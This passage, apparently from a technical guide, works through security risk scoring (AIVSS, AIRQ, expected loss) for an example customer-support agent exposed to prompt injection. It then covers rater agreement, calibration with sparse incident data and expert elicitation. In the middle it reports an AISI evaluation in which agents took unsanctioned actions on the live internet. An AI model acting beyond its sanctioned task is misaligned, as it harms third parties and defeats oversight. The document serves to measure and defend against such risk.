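| User input | 12% | 2 |
| External data | 14% | 3 |
| Memory | 10% | 0 |
| Reasoning | 8% | 2 |
| Planning | 8% | 2 |
| Tool execution | 15% | 3 |
| Orchestration | 10% | 2 |
| Other agents | 8% | 2 |
| Output | 7% | 3 |
| Configuration | 8% | 1 |

External data, tools and output each score 3 because anyone can email the agent, its login reaches every record, and it can write to any address. Memory scores 0 because nothing carries over between sessions. The weighted average is 2.08, which gives A = 4.16. A then rises to 4.8 because the agent has the whole trifecta.

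| Blast-radius factor | Weight | Rating | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 20% | 0 | None |
| File access | 15% | 0 | None |
| Network access | 20% | 3 | Email to any address counts as unrestricted |
| Credentials | 15% | 2 | It works through the database login |
| Autonomous actions | 15% | 3 | It runs all day, and approval is optional |
| Deployment | 15% | 0 | None |

This gives B = 3.38. None of the six factors measures the number of customer records, so the result would be the same with 500 records instead of 500,000. If the defences score 2 for the email filter and 1 each for isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring, then D = 6. This scoring treats the company's internal documents as if they were a vendor's. The AIRQ score is 3.38 × (4.8 × 6 ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ 9.8, or 3.14, which AIRQ labels as high risk.

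The restricted version of the agent can read only the record of the customer it is answering. In AIVSS, confidentiality impact falls to low and the other impacts drop to none, which gives a base score of 6.9. The tools rating falls to 0.5. In AIRQ, the credentials rating falls to 1, but the trifecta floor still applies because the agent reads strangers' emails, sees private data and sends email.

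| | Read-write, all customers | Read-only, one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $41,000 | $1,000 |
| AIVSS | 8.1 (high) | 7.1 (high) |
| AIRQ score | 3.14 (high risk) | 2.79 (critical risk) |

The restriction removes almost 98% of the expected loss. The AIVSS score falls by one point and stays in the same band, so under OWASP's advice the two versions deserve equal priority. The AIRQ score gets worse because the agent has lost capability. Even with another defence point for the restriction, the score would be 3.00, still below the original 3.14.

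The word "high" appears in both scores for the original agent only by coincidence. An AIVSS score describes the severity of one flaw, while an AIRQ score describes the balance between an agent's capability and its defences, on a scale that runs in the opposite direction. Expected loss also depends on how many attacks arrive and what each one costs, which neither score includes. No formula can convert 8.1 or 3.14 into dollars, or one into the other. Adversa AI says that AIVSS and AIRQ don't produce each other's scores.

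Even for ordinary software, scores that measure different things disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted the results of CVSS and three other systems into levels and found little or no agreement among them on the same vulnerabilities.

### Whether two raters get the same score

The running example required dozens of judgements, and another analyst might have made different ones. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, tested how consistently people apply AIVSS. Eight people from universities and industry practised on two examples, then rated threats to the protocol using the CVSS questions and the ten agent traits. The researchers calculated the severity bands from their answers. Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92% of the time (95% interval 85% to 98%), and 111 of 120 ratings matched the original assessor's band.

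That is encouraging for anyone who uses only the bands, but raters can disagree about several traits and still land in the same band, especially since the formula pushes most flaws in capable agents towards the top. The 92% figure also doesn't account for chance agreement. If 90% of ratings fell into one band, two people who assigned bands at random in those proportions would agree at least 81% of the time.

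Adversa AI acknowledges that two raters may give the same agent different base scores and calls the variation "bounded but real", but gives no figure for AIRQ. The closest comparison is *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), in which two assessors rated the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3, the range AIRQ uses for defences. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one level on 97%. Most disagreements were about controls that the assessors could read about in the documentation but couldn't inspect directly. Raters who work from vendors' public documents often have the same problem.

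A one-level difference in a single rating can change an AIRQ label. If another rater gave the support agent's monitoring 0 instead of 1, the agent's score would fall from 3.14 to 2.91, and its label would change from high to critical risk.

An automated pipeline may not solve this problem. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, compared repeated assessments by panels of judges. The overall level was the same in all 8 repeats where a new panel used the same file of evidence, but in only 11 of the 22 where the file also differed, although 84% of the individual ratings that both panels gave in those repeats still matched exactly. Adversa AI's claim of "extremely close" scores assumes the same evidence, but its pipeline also collects the evidence, so a second run could find different documents.

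## Calibrating a score when few attacks are recorded

Two raters can agree on a score and both be wrong, so a score also needs calibration, which means fitting its inputs to evidence and checking that events occur about as often as predicted. Insurers can start from decades of claims when they estimate the risk of house fires. AI agents have far fewer recorded losses, so anyone who scores them must combine those records with test results and expert judgement.

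### What data exist in late 2026

To calculate loss event frequency from records, an analyst needs the number of events and the number of agents that could have had one. A list of incidents doesn't include the number of agents. Suppose public reports describe 50 thefts of customer data through support agents in one year. The rate is 0.05 thefts per agent per year if companies ran 1,000 such agents, but 0.0005 if they ran 100,000.

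Each kind of data has its own gaps:

| Data | Most useful for | Number of agents exposed | Cases that go unreported | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Kinds of attack and failure | Unknown | Incidents that nobody noticed or made public | Flaws, demonstrations and losses can appear together |
| Disclosed breaches | Loss per event | Unknown | Small breaches and any that companies may keep private | Reports need not mention whether an agent was involved |
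| Test results | Attack success rate | Known, as a number of runs | Runs that testers don't publish | "Success" differs between tests |
| Insurers' claims | Loss per event | Insurers know their policies, but not necessarily their customers' agents | Losses below the deductible or outside the policy | Depend on the wording of the policy |

The advantage of insurance claims is that the insurer has checked the amounts and knows how many policies it sold. However, the US claims in Verizon's study cover cyber incidents in general, so they can help estimate the support agent's loss per incident but not how often agents cause incidents. To publish a rate for agents, an insurer would have to record how many agents each customer runs, what those agents can access, and which claims involved an agent.

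Datasets of security "incidents" can also include records that aren't attacks. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, has 7,725 records. According to its documentation, a record can be a real attack, a published vulnerability, a researcher's demonstration or a finding from a security test. The dataset even has a record for each type of attack that a widely used scanning tool can try. Dividing all 7,725 records by a number of agents therefore wouldn't give an attack rate. An analyst can filter the records using labels such as "real-world" and "research".

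### How OWASP weighted votes against records

OWASP, which develops AIVSS, also publishes a list of the top ten security risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, OWASP weighted the practitioners' vote at 75% and incident data at 25%.

ReversingLabs, a software security company, gives details from the document and from Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair. The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort text, which found enough detail to categorize 6,639 of the records. In its own announcement, OWASP (2026) refers only to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", without giving the weights or counts. Many of the records come from vulnerability databases, so some of the 6,639 probably describe flaws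 that nobody ever exploited rather than actual losses.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but that it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database.

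That may be right, but the records can't confirm it. Few recorded injections could also mean that victims didn't recognise them, or that someone filed the resulting theft under data disclosure. And if we read a high count as evidence of danger and a low count as evidence of good defences, no count could lower the ranking. To tell which explanation is right, OWASP would need to know how many injections attackers attempted and how many of those the defences stopped. Even if good defences explain the low public count, it is weak evidence that the support agent is safe unless the agent's defences resemble those of the teams the count covers.

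The weights don't fully explain the final order either. If prompt injection came eleventh on incidents, the weighted average of its two ranks would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote and the records agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the final list, so its average would be about 2 and it would have ranked above prompt injection. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals, or made an exception.

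Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the records, and it ended up seventh. Invicti points out that when a model's output triggers a tool, an incorrect answer leads to a wrong action. For example, an agent could cancel paid bookings by mistake.

### Ten test runs out of 122

Tests at least have a known number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge with seven models. In 10 of these runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%.

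The result also depends on the model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8.2% is therefore an average for this mix of models, and a company that runs only one of them can't use it. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent even though some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. If the 122 runs contain only as much information as 41 independent ones, the interval becomes about 3% to 21%.

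The number of recorded events depends on whether an event means an action, a run or a loss. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in the 10 runs, most of them from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and found no resulting real-world harm. An analyst could therefore record 19 events, 10 or none.

These figures don't apply directly to a company's agent, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a faulty task description also made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It noticed the activity because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it is now checking past evaluations for cases it may have missed. A company with ordinary logs could also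 miss such cases.

### Learning from years without an incident

Most companies have no recorded loss from an agent, and that is evidence too. If loss events arrive independently at a yearly rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T agent-years is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still produce an event-free record 5% of the time is ln(20) ÷ T, or roughly:

> Upper bound on the yearly rate (95%) = 3 ÷ event-free agent-years

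With no events in 30 agent-years, the bound is about 0.1 a year. Those agent-years could come from one agent over 30 years or, more realistically, from 30 similar agents over one year. A company with a single support agent would need 15 event-free years to rule out a rate of 0.2 a year. If the rate is 0.2, there is a 55% chance that the first three years pass without a loss.

The bound covers only events that the company would have detected. If it detects half of its loss events, no detected events in 30 agent-years gives an upper bound of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Thirty agents that share one model and one email filter may also all be vulnerable to the same new trick, in which case they provide much less evidence than 30 separate systems.

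An upper bound isn't a best estimate, and it ignores everything the company knew beforehand. Bayesian updating combines earlier beliefs with new observations. For event rates, analysts often express the earlier belief, called the prior, as a gamma distribution, because the update is then simple arithmetic:

> New estimate = (shape + events observed) ÷ (rate parameter + agent-years observed)

A prior with a shape of 0.5 and a rate parameter of 2.5 years has a mean of 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 loss events a year, the support agent's figure. It works as if the company had already seen half an event in 2.5 agent-years. This is a weak belief, with a 90% range from about 0.0008 to 0.77 events a year. A company with more confidence in the same mean could use a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 10 years. Three agent-years of observation change the two estimates as follows:

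| Events in three agent-years | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 a year | 0.15 a year |
| One | 0.27 a year | 0.23 a year |
| Two | 0.45 a year | 0.31 a year |

With the weak prior and a loss of $200,000 per event, the expected annual loss is $18,000 after three event-free years and $55,000 after one event. A single incident therefore roughly triples the estimate, which matters when a company revises its score in the week after one.

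The new estimate is also a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. With the weak prior, the observed rate gets 55% of the weight after three agent-years and 92% after 30. OWASP gives incident data a fixed 25% weight, regardless of the number of records. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders didn't want one noisy year to override the practitioners. A fixed weight also makes sense if new records have the same gaps as old ones, such as missing private cases, because adding more records doesn't fill those gaps.

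### Why old data lose value

The formula treats every agent-year as equally informative, which is doubtful for agents. The tests by Anthropic and CAISI showed that a new model can cut the attack success rate to a fraction of the old one, and that new attacks can multiply the rate on an unchanged model. An event-free year from 2025 is therefore evidence about the models and attackers of that year.

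One remedy is to discount older observations. Suppose the company gives each year half the weight of the one after it. Three event-free years then count as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 agent-years, and the estimate with the weak prior is 0.12 a year instead of 0.09. The discount moves the estimate back towards the prior but doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse than the old one. The company also has to use judgement in choosing one half as the discount.

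Discounting old data separately for each factor is often better. A new model makes the old attack success rate nearly useless, but losing customers' data costs about as much as before. The number of malicious emails may also stay about the same until a new attack technique becomes widely known. A company that logs attempts, successes and costs separately can therefore keep two of the three when it changes the model, while one that logs only its losses has to discard all three.

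### Estimating the missing numbers with experts

When few attacks are recorded, an analyst can use a structured procedure to get estimates from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from SaferAI, describes one in detail. The procedure can be applied to the support agent because it multiplies much the same factors as the agent's risk score. The paper's results don't transfer, because it models attackers who use AI to commit crimes rather than attacks on AI agents.

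It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The paper's example lists allow 560 combinations, so the team keeps a few that are plausible and representative.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from historical rates and case studies.
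4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do. The team uses benchmarks, because incident reports are too scarce and may not describe new models.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

More detail in step 2 doesn't always improve the estimate. An expert can find it easier to judge one narrow stage than a whole attack, but a list of stages leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Two experts may also imagine different attacks while estimating the same stage, in which case their estimates shouldn't be combined. The paper recommends keeping a stage whole if data exist for its outcome but not for the steps inside it. By that rule, a company that has measured the success rate of complete attacks on its support agent shouldn't split that rate into guesses about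 each stage.

For step 5, the paper follows a protocol called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group, and revise them privately. The organisers then combine the revised figures. For each value, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the two limits.

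That percentage makes experts' answers comparable. Suppose one expert expects 40 attempts a year on the support agent and is 80% sure the number will fall between 10 and 160. If the distribution is log-normal, their 90% range is about 7 to 240. A colleague who gave 10 to 160 as a 90% range would therefore be claiming more certainty.

The organisers also have to keep each expert's answers together, because the answers may be related. An expert who expects skilled attackers may give high estimates for both the number of attempts and the success rate. Each round of the simulation therefore takes all its inputs from one expert chosen at random. Combining one expert's estimate of attempts with another's success rate could describe a situation that neither believes in.

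To adapt step 5, the company could ask the experts, "If attacks succeed in 2% of runs on this benchmark, what share of real attempts would succeed against our agent?" The company can then rerun the benchmark whenever the model changes, without convening a new panel. This saves a lot of work, since the full procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time effort for one scenario. However, the mapping from benchmark results to real success rates is still the experts' opinion.

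### How accurate the experts are

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to produce estimates. Its companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), reports results for nine scenarios and calls them "illustrative at this time". For the scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the team compared human experts with language models playing the part of experts. The humans estimated a much larger increase in total risk from AI, sometimes more than ten times as large, but the comparison doesn't show which group was right.

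An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in the same way. It concluded that the models of the time gave attackers a slight advantage. Models have improved much since then, so that conclusion is out of date, but the mapping from task difficulty to risk might still be usable.

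There are some limited checks on the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which the team secretly falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to a cyber security reviewer, who objected to all three. The test shows that one expert could spot numbers that were wrong enough, but it doesn't establish whether the other nine probabilities were right.

The simulated experts passed a consistency test, in which their estimates of AI's effect differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks that measure similar skills. They also agreed closely with one group of human experts, but less closely with a second group. The paper acknowledges that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Together with the research on political forecasters that Brown and Cox cite, this gives little reason to trust an expert's estimate of attempted attacks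 on an agent without first testing that expert.

A company can run such a test with questions whose answers it already knows, such as last year's spam volume or the cost of past outages. Suppose only 70% of an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value, and the expert then estimates 4 to 400 attempts a year. Assuming the same overconfidence and a log-normal distribution, the company should widen that range to about 1 to 1,550 so that it has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

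### The support agent with wide ranges

Suppose the experts have passed such a test and agree on the following 90% ranges for the support agent:

| Input | Single value | 90% range | Share of log variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 40 | 4 to 400 | 38% |
| Success rate without added controls | 2% | 0.4% to 10% | 18% |
| Share of successful attacks that pass the controls | 25% | 10% to 62.5% | 6% |
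| Mean loss per event | $200,000 | $20,000 to $2 million | 38% |

If each input follows a log-normal distribution and they are independent, nobody needs a simulation. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the variances of the logarithms add up too. The standard deviation of each logarithm is:

> σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

For attempts, this gives 4.61 ÷ 3.29 = 1.40, and a variance of 1.96. The four variances add up to 5.19. The last column of the table shows each input's share of that total, which is its contribution to the uncertainty.

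The median expected annual loss is still $40,000. The 90% range runs from about $900 to $1.7 million, and the mean is the median multiplied by e^(5.19/2), or about $535,000. The result is below the mean in 87% of cases because the top 5% of cases account for 74% of the mean. Reporting only the median or only the mean would hide this spread and skew.

In about one case in 160, the distributions used here let more than 100% of attacks pass the controls, which is impossible. The SaferAI method avoids this by using beta distributions for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. The effect on the total is small here. The long upper tail of the loss distribution is a bigger problem, and the company should ask whether it could lose $2 million per event, several times a year, without switching the agent off.

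### Which data to buy, and whether a control pays

The shares of variance suggest where to spend money on research. The next table shows what would happen if the company learned an input exactly and it turned out to equal its single value:

| What the company learns | 90% range of expected annual loss | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | $900 to $1.7 million | $535,000 |
| Effectiveness of the controls | $1,100 to $1.5 million | $458,000 |
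| Success rate | $1,400 to $1.2 million | $332,000 |
| Attempts, or mean loss | $2,100 to $770,000 | $201,000 |
| Both attempts and mean loss | $6,300 to $255,000 | $75,000 |

An expensive study of the controls would barely narrow the range, even though controls are the part security teams can test most easily. Counting attempts is more useful and may be cheap. If staff search six months of the agent's incoming email and find 20 malicious messages, the 90% range for the number of attempts per year shrinks from 4–400 to about 27–58. This counts only the attacks that staff recognise, so the company would still have to allow for well-disguised ones.

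Most of the range from 0.4% to 10% reflects doubt about whether the test resembles real attacks, which only testing new kinds of attack could reduce. More runs of the same test would narrow the statistical interval, to about 1.3% to 3.1% with 20 successes in a thousand attempts, but would leave that doubt unchanged. To estimate the loss per event, the company could ask its insurer about claims from similar businesses or get quotes for the work that follows a leak.

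Learning more is worthwhile only if it could change a decision. Suppose a vendor offers another control that would stop half of the remaining loss events, for $80,000 a year. If the company uses the single values, it would expect the control to save only $20,000 a year and would turn it down. With the ranges, the mean saving is about $268,000 a year, so the company should buy the control, even though it saves more than it costs in only 27% of cases.

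Since a few extreme cases drive that mean, the company should check how much the answer depends on them. If it caps the expected loss at $1.7 million a year, the mean saving falls to $113,000, which is still above the price.

Now suppose the agent has already run for a year without a loss event, and the company would have noticed one. The ranges imply a mean of 1.0 loss events a year, five times the median of 0.2, because of the cases with a great many successful attacks. Those cases hardly ever produce an event-free year. Weighting every case by its chance of producing one lowers the mean to 0.23 events a year and the mean expected loss to about $121,000. The control would then save about $61,000 a year, so it no longer pays:

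| Estimate | Mean saving from the control | Worth $80,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | $20,000 | No |
| Ranges | $268,000 | Yes |
| Ranges, with expected loss capped at $1.7 million | $113,000 | Yes |
| Ranges, after one event-free year | $61,000 | No |

One year without a recorded incident doesn't prove that an agent is safe, but it is good evidence against the worst cases, and here it is free. That evidence is worthless if nobody was monitoring for attacks, so the company would benefit from spending some of the $80,000 to find out whether it would have noticed a theft.

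### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A company can check its forecasts only if it writes them down before the outcome. It should record the agent, its model and controls, the period and what will count as a loss event. The forecast should be a number, such as 0.2 loss events next year, because no outcome could prove a label like "high risk" wrong. The company can test such numbers against outcomes, at least across many agents. If it changes the model or adds a control partway through the period, it should close the old forecast and start another. Otherwise, when better controls prevent losses, the original high score will look like a false alarm.

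A year of data from one agent provides little evidence about whether a forecast is accurate. A forecast of 0.2 events a year implies an 18% chance of at least one event, so it is compatible with a year that has an event and a year that has none. A company with 50 such agents would expect 10 events a year. If the events are independent, any count from 4 to 17 would be consistent with the forecast, so the company could detect a forecast that was off by a factor of three, but not one that was off by a third. An insurer with 1,000 such agents would expect 200 events and could detect an error of about 15%.

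The factors are easier to check than the losses, because attempts happen more often. A forecast of 40 attempts a year implies about 10 in the next quarter. If staff find 30, the company knows within three months that its figure was too low, probably long before a loss occurs. It can also check its ranges. Of 20 independent 90% ranges, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 14 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, since with well-calibrated ranges, 14 or fewer would contain it only about 1% of the time.

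To compare two scoring methods, the company can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose 18 of 100 agents have a loss event in a year:

| Forecast | Events that occurred | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 18% for all 100 agents | 18 | 0.148 |
| 50% for 20 agents, 10% for the other 80 | 10 among the 20, 8 among the 80 | 0.122 |

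Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but only the one with two groups helps the company decide which agents to review. Any agent score has to beat the baseline of assigning every agent 18%, which requires no scoring.

To test forecasts about AI misuse, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes registering predictions before studies that measure how much AI helps attackers. It also suggests comparing predictions with attack statistics from security companies, although models and attacks change at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a trend. A company that scores its agents could similarly predict the success rate of a new red-team exercise before it starts. The exercise would test that prediction within weeks, but the company would still need its own logs to test its estimate of the number of attempts.
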